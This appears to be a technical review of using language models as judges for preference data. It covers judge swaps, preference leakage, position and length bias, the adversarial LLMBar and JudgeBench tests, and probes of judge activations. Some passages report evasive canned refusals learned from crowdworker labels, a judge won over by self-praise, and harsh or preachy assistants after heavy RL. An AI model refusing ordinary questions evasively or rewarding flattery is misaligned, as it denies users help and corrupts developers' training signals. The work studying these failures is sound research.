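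This conversion discards the size of the difference between scores. Suppose four responses average 4.5, 4.25, 3.25 and 2.5. The first is always the winner, but a third of the time the loser is the second, which may differ from it by only one point on one aspect. That pair gets the same label as a pair scoring 4.5 and 2.5.

Tülu 3 also reports one of the few tests that change only the judge. Five judges labelled the same 10,000 randomly chosen UltraFeedback prompts and responses, and the researchers trained a policy on each set of labels.

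| Judge | Average of 12 benchmarks | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 20.6 | 60.4 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 21.5 | 59.0 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 20.6 | 59.9 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 21.4 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 18.6 | 58.2 | 62.2 |

The averages span only 0.7 points. When the researchers repeated the SFT stage with different random seeds, the average varied by 0.3 points over five seeds for their 8-billion-parameter model and by 2.6 points over three seeds for the 70-billion-parameter model. The ranking of the judges could easily be partly due to chance. The researchers chose GPT-4o for its ease of use, price and speed.

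Averages over twelve benchmarks may also hide an effect on helpfulness, since many of them test knowledge, mathematics or code. AlpacaEval measures helpfulness more directly, and the policy trained on Llama 3.1 70B's labels scored two to three points below the others on it. With 805 prompts, the standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, so this is only slight evidence that Llama 3.1 70B is a weaker judge. The policy trained on its labels also scored lowest on IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys checkable constraints such as a word limit.

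All five judges were chat models that had already been through preference training. The test therefore suggests that a developer loses little by choosing a cheaper model from this group, but it doesn't show how much they would lose by using a judge that has only had SFT. The researchers also regenerated three existing preference datasets with their pipeline and trained better policies on them than on the originals. Since they replaced the responses as well as the labels, the improvement can't be credited to GPT-4o's judgement alone.

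Some later projects stopped using a judge for these pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Olmo 2 also trained on judge-scored pairs, but that those of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used delta learning. This approach pairs a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family, such as the 32-billion and 0.6-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, and labels the large model's response as the better one. The rule takes no extra computation to apply, but it mislabels the pair whenever the small model gives the better answer, and it limits developers to subjects that the model family handles well. In the paper's experiments, delta learning worked well only with DPO. The paper's own pipeline again uses a large model as the judge, which compares only two responses per prompt.

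### Preference training or general ability

GPT-4's success as a judge doesn't by itself show that RLHF was the cause. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert dates reliable judging to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and describes Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as too unreliable to supervise data pipelines. Yet GPT-3.5-Turbo and the chat version of Llama 2 had both been trained with RLHF. If his account is right, RLHF was not enough to produce a good judge, and GPT-4 judged well because it was more capable.

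Lambert also points out that developers now train leading models extensively to judge responses, because they and their customers use the models as judges. A recent chat model may judge well because of this training, which an SFT model could also receive. Comparing a current commercial model with a self-aligned model from 2023 would therefore also measure the effect of this training.

A more capable model isn't always closer to human judgement. In *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), two of the researchers scored 20 samples of code for each of several qualities, and GPT-3.5 generally agreed with them more than GPT-4 did. On readability, GPT-3.5's agreement with the two people was 0.83 and 0.91 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-4's was 0.48 and 0.43. Twenty samples per quality and two annotators are too few to overturn the general ranking of the models, but the result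 suggests that the ranking may not hold for every kind of label. The researchers also saw signs that GPT-4-Turbo favoured certain response styles.

### The human labels behind the judge

A dataset labelled by GPT-4 can depend on human comparisons even if it contains none, because OpenAI collected human preferences to train GPT-4. This dependence hardly matters to someone who only wants to save money, since OpenAI has already paid for those preferences, but it matters much more to researchers like Sun and colleagues, who wanted to do without human comparisons.

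The judge also inherits any flaws in those comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that assistants trained on their human harmlessness labels often answered sensitive questions with canned replies such as "I can't answer that". They thought their crowdworkers, who only had to pick the less harmful reply, had probably rewarded evasion in a large share of the data. A judge trained on these labels would probably favour evasive replies too, and would pass that preference on to every assistant trained on its labels.

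The assistants trained on the judge's harmlessness labels in *Constitutional AI* were almost never evasive. This was partly because they had already imitated the rewritten answers, but the judge's lack of preference training may also have helped. In the basic version, the judge was a pretrained model that had never learned from the crowdworkers' choices.

With too much reinforcement learning, those assistants developed different faults, becoming harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts or ending replies with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers reworded some principles to discourage the judge from choosing preachy or accusatory responses, which seemed to help. A developer can fix an unwanted preference this way if it comes from the written instructions. If it comes from a commercial model's training, the developer can adjust the prompt but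 can't inspect or change the human data that caused it.

### Related judges and students

Chat models tend to prefer their own responses, which Lambert and others call self-preference bias. It is hard to measure because a strong model's responses may actually be better. The bias could affect the labels in *UltraFeedback*, since GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 models in the pool. If models were drawn uniformly from the pool, GPT-4 wrote one of the four responses for about 24% of the prompts and then scored it against the other three.

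*JudgeLM* (2023) checked whether its smaller judges, trained on GPT-4's judgements, had inherited this bias and favoured GPT-4's answers over those of GPT-3.5. It concluded that GPT-4's wins overwhelmingly reflected better answers.

A model can also favour text written by another model that was trained on its outputs. To study this, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts in *Preference Leakage*. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a pretrained student model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students in pairs.

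Preference leakage is the extra credit that a judge gives to a student because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. The two may be the same model, one may descend from the other by fine-tuning or by training on its outputs, or they may belong to the same family. To measure leakage, Li and colleagues compare how two judges rate the same student. If W(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of generator i, their score simplifies to

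$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i)-W(i,j)}{W(i,i)+W(i,j)}+\frac{W(j,j)-W(j,i)}{W(j,j)+W(j,i)}\right]$$

Suppose that each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60%, while the other judge gives that student 40%. Both fractions equal 20/100, so the score is 20%. This design avoids the main difficulty with self-preference, since a student that is simply better should win under both judges. The averages over two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and the more difficult Arena-Hard, were:

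| Pair of generators, also used as judges | Student: Mistral-7B | Student: Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score of 27.9% corresponds to win rates of about 64% and 36%, which is enough to reverse many comparisons between assistants. But the effect nearly disappears for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Perhaps neither model favours its own student, or perhaps the two have similar preferences and favour both students equally. The score can't detect such a shared bias because it only measures disagreement between judges. If the bias is shared, a judge from a different company isn't necessarily independent.

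Leakage increased with the share of synthetic data in the student's training set and was strongest in the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up repeated surface features such as formatting. Leakage also affected subjective questions more than others, which is a concern for judgements of helpfulness.

These experiments concern judges that evaluate trained student models, so they don't directly measure errors in training labels, but they do show how a developer can be misled about the value of a judge's labels. If one model labels the training data and a related model grades the resulting assistant, the assistant may score higher because it has picked up a style familiar to the grader. The Tülu 3 judge swap shows no obvious sign of this. On AlpacaEval, which uses a GPT-4 model as its grader, the policy trained on Llama 3.1 405B's labels scored 21.5, and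 the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 20.6.

The risk of bias in the labels depends on who wrote the responses. A judge that recognizes its own style can favour it when the pool includes responses from itself or related models. In SALMON, the self-aligned model wrote both responses in every pair, so favouring its own work could not decide the winner, although it might still have favoured the response more typical of its writing.

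### Probabilities from chat models

In *Constitutional AI*, the pretrained judge's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on the researchers' own test pairs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) shows that chat models that explain themselves before giving a verdict produce much less usable probabilities. The study measured how widely a judge spreads its probability over possible verdicts, with and without a brief explanation beforehand, on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two datasets with known preferred responses.

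When GPT-4o ranked pairs from RewardBench, the standard deviation of its verdicts was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. On MT-Bench it fell from 0.114 to 0.012. The verdicts of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B varied more, and an explanation reduced their standard deviation from 0.318 to 0.215 on RewardBench and from 0.331 to 0.186 on MT-Bench.

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers often disagreed about which response was better, so a judge that is almost certain about every pair in that data must be overconfident by the standard of those labels. A narrow spread wouldn't be a fault if the judge were nearly always right. The measurements don't show that RLHF caused the narrow spread, because both models had already had preference training and they differ greatly in size. For a developer who wants soft labels, they do support reading the judge's probabilities before it writes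 any explanation. UltraFeedback-style scoring doesn't use token probabilities, so it needs another way to record close calls, which the Tülu 3 researchers' winner-and-loser format doesn't provide.

### Weighing a strong judge against people and weak judges

Price explains much of the current practice. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. The preference data for the larger Tülu 3 model contains 334,302 pairs, which would cost about $334,000 to label with humans at a dollar each, or about $3,300 with a model at a cent each.

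Even so, developers still buy human labels. Lambert writes that academic studies find synthetic preferences about as good as human ones, while frontier laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. NVIDIA's open models use a mixture of human preferences and model feedback. Lambert advises starting with a model's labels and expecting to add human ones as a project grows. He says no study has worked out the right balance of the two across different kinds of task.

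Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. This fits the worry that a judge repeats the same mistake across a whole dataset. The rule is less convincing as a general law, because the crowdworkers also had a consistent bias towards evasive replies, which assistants learned.

The same worry applies at least as much to weak judges. Sun and colleagues' self-aligned judge chose the worse response four times out of five when that response contained a sentence of self-praise. Replacing an RLHF-trained judge with a self-aligned one removes the influence of someone else's human labels, but it doesn't remove errors of this kind. Some of the problems with a strong judge are also easier to manage. A developer can leave the judge's own responses out of the pool, have people or an unrelated model evaluate the assistant,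 and read the judge's probabilities before it writes an explanation.

This is a good argument for the strong judge if it is clearly more accurate about helpfulness, but a much weaker one if the difference is small. Suppose an RLHF-trained judge agreed with people on 72% of pairs and a self-aligned judge on 68.4%. The stronger judge would label 36 more pairs correctly in every 1,000. If the pool then included responses from models related to the stronger judge, a bias towards those responses that reduced the number of correct labels by 36 per 1,000 would cancel this advantage. Testing on Anthropic's pairs can't detect that loss, because neither response in them comes from a model related to a judge such as GPT-4.

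## How a weak judge comes to prefer the less helpful response

Sun and colleagues report that their self-aligned judge sometimes failed to pick the more helpful response, but they don't explain why. Tests of other judges point to four kinds of error. A judge can favour a response because of where it appears, follow length and polish instead of substance, miss errors in the content, or misapply the question it was asked. Hardly any of these tests separately examine judges that have had only SFT or self-alignment, so most of the evidence comes from chat models of very different strength.

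### Favouring a position

Suppose that a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and one response recommends six minutes and the other twelve. A judge that leans only slightly towards six will still choose the same position in both orders if its position effect b outweighs its content preference c. Lee and colleagues counted such cases for three sizes of PaLM 2, which compared summaries of Reddit posts after writing out their reasoning:

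| Judge | Pairs on which it chose the same position in both orders | Position it chose in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 18% | First, 94% of the time |
| PaLM 2 S (small) | 21% | Second, 91% of the time |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 56% | Second, 99% of the time |

The 56% doesn't show a bias by itself, because a judge that chose at random would also pick the same position in both orders on half of the pairs. But random choices would favour the two positions equally, and when PaLM 2 XS picked the same position twice, it was almost always the second. Lee and colleagues suggest that more capable models judge the content more faithfully, so position influences them less. However, a large model can still be inconsistent. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, found that Falcon-180B-Chat, a very large chat model,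 kept its verdict after a swap on only 12% of pairs when it reasoned before choosing.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, traced part of this position bias to a few attention heads, the components of a model that move information between places in the text. Switching off the heads they ranked highest reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Heads they identified on one benchmark also accounted for about half of the bias on others. Some of the bias therefore seems to be much the same whatever the responses contain, which is the part that averaging over both orders removes.

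If the judge has no content preference (c = 0), averaging the two orders can't create one. The average will be close to 0.50, and any small position effect that doesn't cancel will decide the winner. With judges that reason in writing, these near-ties often come from two extreme probabilities. For example, a judge might give response 1 a probability of 0.02 when it comes first and 0.97 when it comes second. The average is 0.495, so a hard label would record response 1 as the loser.

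These near-ties may explain much of the gap between small and large judges. After averaging, PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on 62.7% of the summary pairs and PaLM 2 L on 78.0%. If the averaged verdict had only a 50% chance of being right wherever position had determined both verdicts, the small model must have agreed with people on about 79% of its other pairs, and the large one on about 84%. Most of the 15-point gap would then come from how often the small model had no usable content preference, and much less from bad choices when it had one. The assumption is a little harsh, since a weak content preference can still be informative. The pairs on which the small model was consistent were also probably easier.

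### Following polish instead of the instruction

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on eight benchmarks, and averaging over both orders of the responses raised the judges' mean accuracy on seven. The exception was the adversarial part of LLMBar, which Zeng and colleagues designed so that the worse response often looks better. Averaging lowered accuracy there from 48.3% to 45.6%, because position bias had partly hidden a preference for longer responses.

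LLMBar has 419 pairs, 319 of them adversarial. In each pair, one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. For the largest adversarial group, the researchers matched each instruction with a similar one from the same dataset. A weak model answered the original instruction and a stronger model or a person answered the similar one, so the second response was better written but answered the wrong request. In other groups, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction or the deceptive response. The researchers then discarded pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right and checked the rest by hand.

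In an invented example of such a pair, a user asks for "The train leaves at nine" to be turned into a question. Response A is "Does the train leave at nine?" Response B is longer and friendlier but useless for the task, because it confirms that the train leaves at nine, advises arriving fifteen minutes early and lists what to bring instead of writing the question.

Expert annotators agreed with each other on 94% of a sample of LLMBar pairs, so noisy human labels can't explain much of a judge's failure here. GPT-4's accuracy depended on both the pairs and the prompt:

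| Prompt given to GPT-4 | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| With written rules for judging | 95.5% | 80.8% |
| With rules, reasoning before the verdict | 94.5% | 76.6% |
| With rules, criteria and a model answer that GPT-4 wrote first | 96.0% | 82.8% |

GPT-4 was less accurate on the adversarial pairs when it reasoned before its verdict than when it was given the rules alone. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often favoured the better-looking response even more strongly. Once a judge has started to praise a response's tone and detail, it is probably less likely to reject that response.

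The weaker judges, ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and Falcon, scored around or below 50% on the adversarial pairs. The filtering made the test especially hard for ChatGPT, but not directly for the other two. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, the RLHF-trained model that would have made the best comparison with Sun and colleagues' judge, did about as well as chance. RLHF therefore doesn't ensure that a judge can disregard how polished a response is.

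Reward models had the same weakness. One trained on human labels scored 70.0% on the natural pairs and 38.0% on the adversarial ones, while a companion model trained on language models' labels scored 68.0% and 31.1%. The two scored nearly the same on natural pairs, so the difference between them only shows when a response's appearance conflicts with its quality. Zeng and colleagues similarly found that strong and weak judges scored much closer together on three older benchmarks than on LLMBar.

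A weak judge may prefer a less helpful response because it is longer. Thorough answers are often long, so a judge that favours length will still be right on many ordinary pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that judges represent length along a particular direction in their activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model reads. Removing that direction changed the length bias from 0.41 to −0.11 on their scale but didn't improve agreement with human labels, so correcting the bias evidently wasn't enough to make the judges favour the better response.

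Developers can't use LLMBar to estimate how often this error occurs in practice, because its pairs were selected to mislead judges. In SALMON, one model wrote both responses to each prompt, so large differences in polish were probably less common than in LLMBar.

### Judging a question the model can't solve

A user asks for the original price of a shirt that costs £40 after a 20% discount. Response A divides 40 by 0.8 and gets £50. Response B works out that 20% of 40 is 8, adds that to 40 and gets £48. Response B is wrong, but a judge that would have made the same mistake will accept the working as correct. The two responses can be equally long, polite and relevant, so the judge has to check the arithmetic to tell which is better.

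Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built 350 pairs of this kind from exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems with known answers. They sampled several responses to each question from GPT-4o, kept the questions it answered correctly only some of the time, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both, style offers little clue to which is correct. They rank following the instruction above correctness, and correctness above style. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt an answer.

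Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score about 25%, so a score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a judge favours wrong answers. JudgeLM-7B, a judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts, scored 25.1%. When prompted to write their own answers first, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.9%, GPT-4o 56.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%. o3-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 80.9%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but their ranking is consistent with the idea that a judge has to be able to solve the problem.

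Tan and colleagues tested that idea by asking four models to answer the questions as well as judge the pairs:

| Model | All questions: solving | All questions: judging | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
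| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Overall, each model judged answers about as well as it solved the problems itself. Judging was easier than solving in mathematics, perhaps because a faulty step is visible once someone has written it down. In coding, judging was harder for every model, even though the correct program is already on the page and the judge has only two options. Claude solved 88% of the programming problems but picked the correct program in only 64% of pairs, so being able to write a correct program evidently isn't enough to spot the fault in someone else's. Gemini's 26% is about what coin tosses would give. There were only 42 coding pairs, but the drop from solving to judging is large for all four models.

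Training can also improve judging without a stronger underlying model. A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.3%, while Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 40.9% as a judge. This comparison favours the reward model, which scores each response separately and so can't lose points for changing its verdict when the order of the responses changes. But a pairwise judge fine-tuned from the same model, which could lose points that way, also beat the base model, scoring 53.4%. The improvement didn't extend to code, where four of the five reward models in the study scored exactly 50%.

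Self-aligned judges face a particular difficulty because they compare responses they wrote themselves. Tan and colleagues had Claude write a second set of pairs, and Claude judged only 44.8% of these correctly, compared with 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs. Claude's pairs were somewhat harder in general, but GPT-4o's accuracy was only 2.7 points lower on them than on its own pairs (53.9% compared with 56.6%). Selecting only questions that the writer answers inconsistently exaggerates the effect, but those are the questions on which a self-aligned model would most need a reliable judge.

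### Misreading the judging question

SFT teaches a model to answer users, so when a prompt contains a user's question, two replies and a request to name the better one, the model may start writing its own reply instead. Suppose a user asks for a synonym of "happy", response A is "glad" and response B is "glade". The judge gives "A" a probability of 0.001 and "B" 0.002, and nearly all the rest goes to words that would begin its own answer. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 gives "glade" 0.67, the same result as if the judge had originally put 0.67 on "B" and 0.33 on "A". A developer can catch this by recording the total probability of "A" and "B" before rescaling.

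Mukherjee and Sitaram show how common the format problem can be. They fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B, an instruction-tuned model, on 3,349 human-labelled comparisons. Only 0.3% of its answers had the expected format before fine-tuning, and all of them did afterwards. But its accuracy on 590 held-out pairs fell from 70.0% to 65.9%. The fall came from safety pairs, and without them accuracy rose slightly, from 69.0% to 71.5%. The researchers used a standard recipe without tuning it, so better fine-tuning might have helped more. However, they took verdicts from the probabilities of the verdict tokens, and by that measure the model was already fairly accurate before it learned the format.

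Misapplying the criterion is a separate problem, and it seems to cause more errors. When Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few general rules, such as prioritising honest execution of the instruction, its accuracy on adversarial pairs rose from 73.1% to 80.8%. The rules contained no facts about the responses, so GPT-4 must already have been able to detect many of the failures it had let pass. The self-aligned judge in SALMON showed a more basic form of the problem, since its accuracy on helpfulness pairs hardly changed when it was asked about harm instead.

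In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat judging as a skill that a model has to learn, and train it in three stages. SFT on worked judgements teaches the model to apply written criteria and to give its reasoning before its verdict. Preference training on pairs with altered order, length or formatting then discourages it from reacting to those features. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching the same verdict whether it scores responses singly or compares them. Together, the three stages raised an 8-billion-parameter model's agreement with human annotators from 69.6% to 76.8% on one test. Without the SFT stage, agreement was only 74.1%, a larger loss than from leaving out either of the other stages. SFT can therefore improve a judge if its examples include judging, unlike those in Self-Align.

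### Whether the information is missing or unused

A judge that picks the worse response may have no information about which is better, or it may have information that doesn't reach its verdict. The remedies differ, because a developer can't extract knowledge that the model lacks. Mukherjee and Sitaram investigated this by training small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of their 50 judges. The simpler of their two probes works as follows:

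1. Run the judge on a pair in both orders, leaving its weights unchanged, and save every layer's activations at the point where it would name the winner.
2. Apply the model's own output step to each layer. This technique, the logit lens, gives the verdict that the layer would produce if it were the last.
3. Average each layer's reading over the two orders.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the human choice from the readings, and test it on pairs that it did not see during fitting.

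If v̄ₗ is the averaged reading of layer l in favour of response A, the probe computes

$$P(\text{A is better})=\sigma\Big(w_0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}w_l\,\bar v_l\Big)$$

Human labels determine the weights w. A judge with 40 layers needs only 41 of them. The other probe skips the logit lens and uses 48 components that summarize the raw activations, so it has access to more information. The mean accuracies over the 50 judges, on five of the eight benchmarks, were:

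| Benchmark | Length alone | Judge's verdict, averaged over orders | Logit-lens probe | Raw-activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 80% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 49% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |

On LLMBar, the probes were far more accurate than the judges they came from. In a separate test, a probe that combined the final layer with the middle ones reached 73.8%, against 45.4% for the averaged verdicts. A probe using only the final layer reached 58.2%, a small gain that reversing the verdicts of usually wrong judges would also produce. Most of the improvement therefore came from the middle layers.

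The table also shows that a rule that always picks the shorter response is right about 80% of the time on LLMBar, so a probe trained on LLMBar's labels could simply learn that rule. To test this, the researchers removed whatever nine surface features could explain, including length, position, lists, headings and bold text, and fitted the probes again. The logit-lens probe then scored 61.0% and the raw-activation probe 68.6%. With shuffled labels, they scored 50.0% and 50.7%, close to chance. On a subset balanced for length, the probe scored 68.4% and the judges' verdicts 48.2%. Surface features therefore account for roughly half of the probes' advantage over chance.

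That remainder may not be a general sense of which response is better. In much of LLMBar's adversarial part, a weak model wrote the better response and a stronger writer wrote the worse one, so a probe could learn to recognize the weak model's writing, which the nine features may not capture. Probes also transferred badly between benchmarks. One trained on LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2 was 29 points less accurate than the judges' own verdicts. This poor transfer doesn't settle what the probes had learned, because a probe that detects whether a response follows the instruction might also fail on a test of something else.

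The logit lens, which doesn't use human labels to set its weights, gave the wrong verdict on the adversarial pairs at every depth, so the right verdict did not appear in a middle layer and then disappear. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim only that human preferences can be recovered from the activations, not that the judge used them. Their probe is practical if a developer has a few hundred human labels for the same kind of pair. In one small test, they trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on LLMBar pairs and checked its preferences on 80 others. It agreed with the human labels on 46.3% of them after training on a judge's verdicts, 78.7% after training on the probe's labels and 82.5% after training on human labels.

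On JudgeBench, the probes did no better than the verdicts. We would expect this if the judges couldn't work out which solution was correct, but a simple probe can also miss information that is present in a more complicated form. On the Anthropic pairs, which matter most for helpfulness, the probes did slightly worse than the averaged verdicts. There is no sign that a probe could extract good helpfulness judgements from weak judges on such data, though any such judgements would be hard to detect using labels on which people disagree so often.

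### Which errors average out

For training purposes, a judge's errors are random if they are unrelated to any feature of the responses, and systematic if the judge keeps rewarding the same feature. Only random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of labels.

Position bias is close to random if the developer shuffles the responses or averages over both orders. It becomes systematic if, for example, the stronger of two models always supplies the first response. Format failures should behave similarly, because a bias towards answering "A" cancels out when the responses swap places.

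Missing knowledge causes both random and systematic errors. A judge that can't follow either of two proofs is effectively guessing, and the mean accuracy of 54.5% on JudgeBench suggests a lot of guessing. But a judge that thinks you can undo a percentage discount by adding the same percentage back to the reduced price will reward that mistake every time it appears. A judge that can't assess the content may also choose by length or tone, and so consistently prefer the more polished response.

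The preference for polish is clearly systematic, because random errors alone would not bring accuracy below 50%, except by chance. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, 72% of Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges scored below 50%, although the median judge scored 89% on the easier pairs. The self-praise attack on SALMON's judge exposed the same type of error.

Accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic. On the Anthropic data, length predicts the human choice no better than chance. A judge that picked the longer response whenever it was unsure would therefore score about the same as one that guessed at random, but only the first judge's labels would teach a reward model to favour length.

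## Size, fine-tuning or preference training: what makes a judge more accurate

A developer who wants fewer of these errors can choose a judge that is larger, has been fine-tuned differently, or has also had preference training. The evidence is clearest for size.

### Larger judges on summaries

On the Reddit summaries that Lee and colleagues used, PaLM 2 L agreed with human annotators on 78.0% of pairs, PaLM 2 S on 73.8% and PaLM 2 XS on 62.7%. All three had been through instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many kinds of task, but not reinforcement learning.

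The large model's score suggests that a judge doesn't need RLHF. It doesn't show that any kind of SFT is enough, because instruction tuning usually includes many classification and multiple-choice tasks, which are closer to judging than the questions and replies that Self-Align used.

The 78.0% also overstates the judge's accuracy, because Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs where the annotator clearly preferred one summary, meaning those marked 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale. They conclude that the judge does well in absolute terms by comparing its result with an estimate from the OpenAI researchers who collected the data, that two people agree on 73% to 77% of pairs. But that estimate includes pairs where the preference was less clear. Two people would presumably agree more often on the filtered pairs, so PaLM 2 L may still be worse than a human annotator.

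### What a better prompt adds

Lee and colleagues also varied the prompt for the large model, using helpfulness and harmlessness pairs from the Anthropic data as well as summaries. Their short prompt asks little more than which response is better, and the detailed one resembles the instructions for human annotators. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
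|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Short, with reasoning before the verdict | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Short, with two worked examples | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Detailed | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed, with reasoning before the verdict | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Detailed, with eight worked examples | 69.8 | – | – |

Accuracy on helpfulness ranged from 66.8% to 69.1% across the ten prompts tested, with a standard error of roughly 0.8 points on each figure. The 69.1% is slightly optimistic because the best prompt was picked using the same pairs that measured its accuracy. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.3 points with the short prompt and barely raised it with the detailed one.

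Worked examples lowered accuracy on summaries and helpfulness. To check whether they had chosen a bad example, the researchers repeated the one-example prompt on summaries with ten different ones. The best of these only equalled the 76.1% that the short prompt had reached without any. They suggest that the judge could already do the task and that the examples interfered. Examples did not lower accuracy on harmlessness, perhaps because that prompt asks for the *more harmful* response, and two answered examples may make the judge less likely to name the better response by default.

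The judge sometimes misread the text in its written reasoning. In one post, the poster worries because a girlfriend hasn't started college yet. The judge rejected a summary for saying she had graduated, but the summary didn't say that. Averaging the verdicts from 16 sampled explanations didn't fix such errors. Accuracy on summaries fell from 78.0% to 76.2% with a little randomness in the sampling, and to 72.8% with a lot. Bai and colleagues gained slightly from averaging five samples on their own test, so the technique doesn't help reliably.

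The judge's size changed accuracy on summaries much more than any of these prompts changed accuracy on helpfulness. Lee and colleagues' largest judge was 15 points more accurate than their smallest on summaries, but they didn't compare sizes on helpfulness pairs, so the gap may not hold there.

### Helpfulness scores side by side

The self-aligned judge in SALMON scored 68.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, about the same as PaLM 2 L. Reward models that had learned from human comparisons did better:

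| Model | Preference training | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L as a judge, ten prompts | None | 66.8–69.1% |
| Self-aligned LLaMA-2-70b as a judge | None | 68.4% |
| LLaMA-2 helpfulness reward model (70B) | Human comparisons | 72.0% |
| PaLM 2 XS as a reward model | Anthropic's human comparisons | 76.0% |

Lee and colleagues tested their judge on a sample of the training split and their reward model on held-out pairs, and Sun and colleagues ran a separate test. Because the test pairs differ, a difference of a point or two between rows means little.

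The 76.0% is still striking because PaLM 2 XS was by far the weakest of the three judges on summaries. After training on more than 40,000 human comparisons, it matched human judgments of helpfulness more often than the large model did. Its accuracy on summaries also rose, from 62.7% as a judge to 79.3% as a reward model, although the pairs in the two tests may not have been equally difficult.

Training a model directly on comparisons between responses can evidently make up for a large difference in size. But standard RLHF trains only the reward model this way, not the assistant. Part of the gain may also come from fitting the preferences of one group of annotators, as with the human datasets that Cui and colleagues added to GPT-4's labels.

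### The highest score that noisy labels allow

Whether 68% is a poor score depends on how high a perfect judge could score. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of a sample of pairs. Suppose that each person picks the truly better response with probability q, independently and on every pair alike. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is

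$$A=q^2+(1-q)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If people agree with each other 63% of the time (A = 0.63), each label has about a 75.5% chance of being right (q ≈ 0.755). A perfect judge matches the label whenever the label is right, so it would score about 75.5%, well above the rate at which people agree.

But disagreements probably cluster on close pairs, which lowers the ceiling. If everyone agreed on 26% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, two people would again agree 63% of the time, but no judge could score above 63% except by luck. The ceiling for real annotators should be between these two figures.

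The PaLM 2 XS reward model's 76.0% is slightly above the first figure and far above the second. Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample was unusually poor, in which case both ceilings are too low. The crowdworkers may also share habits that the researchers lack, such as rewarding replies that contain web addresses. A reward model can learn such habits from the crowdworkers' choices, so 76% is probably not a realistic target for a judge without access to those choices.

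Noisy labels also make judges look more alike than they are. If a judge picks the truly better response with probability a, and every pair is equally likely to carry a wrong label, the judge matches the label with probability

$$m=aq+(1-a)(1-q)=(1-q)+(2q-1)\,a$$

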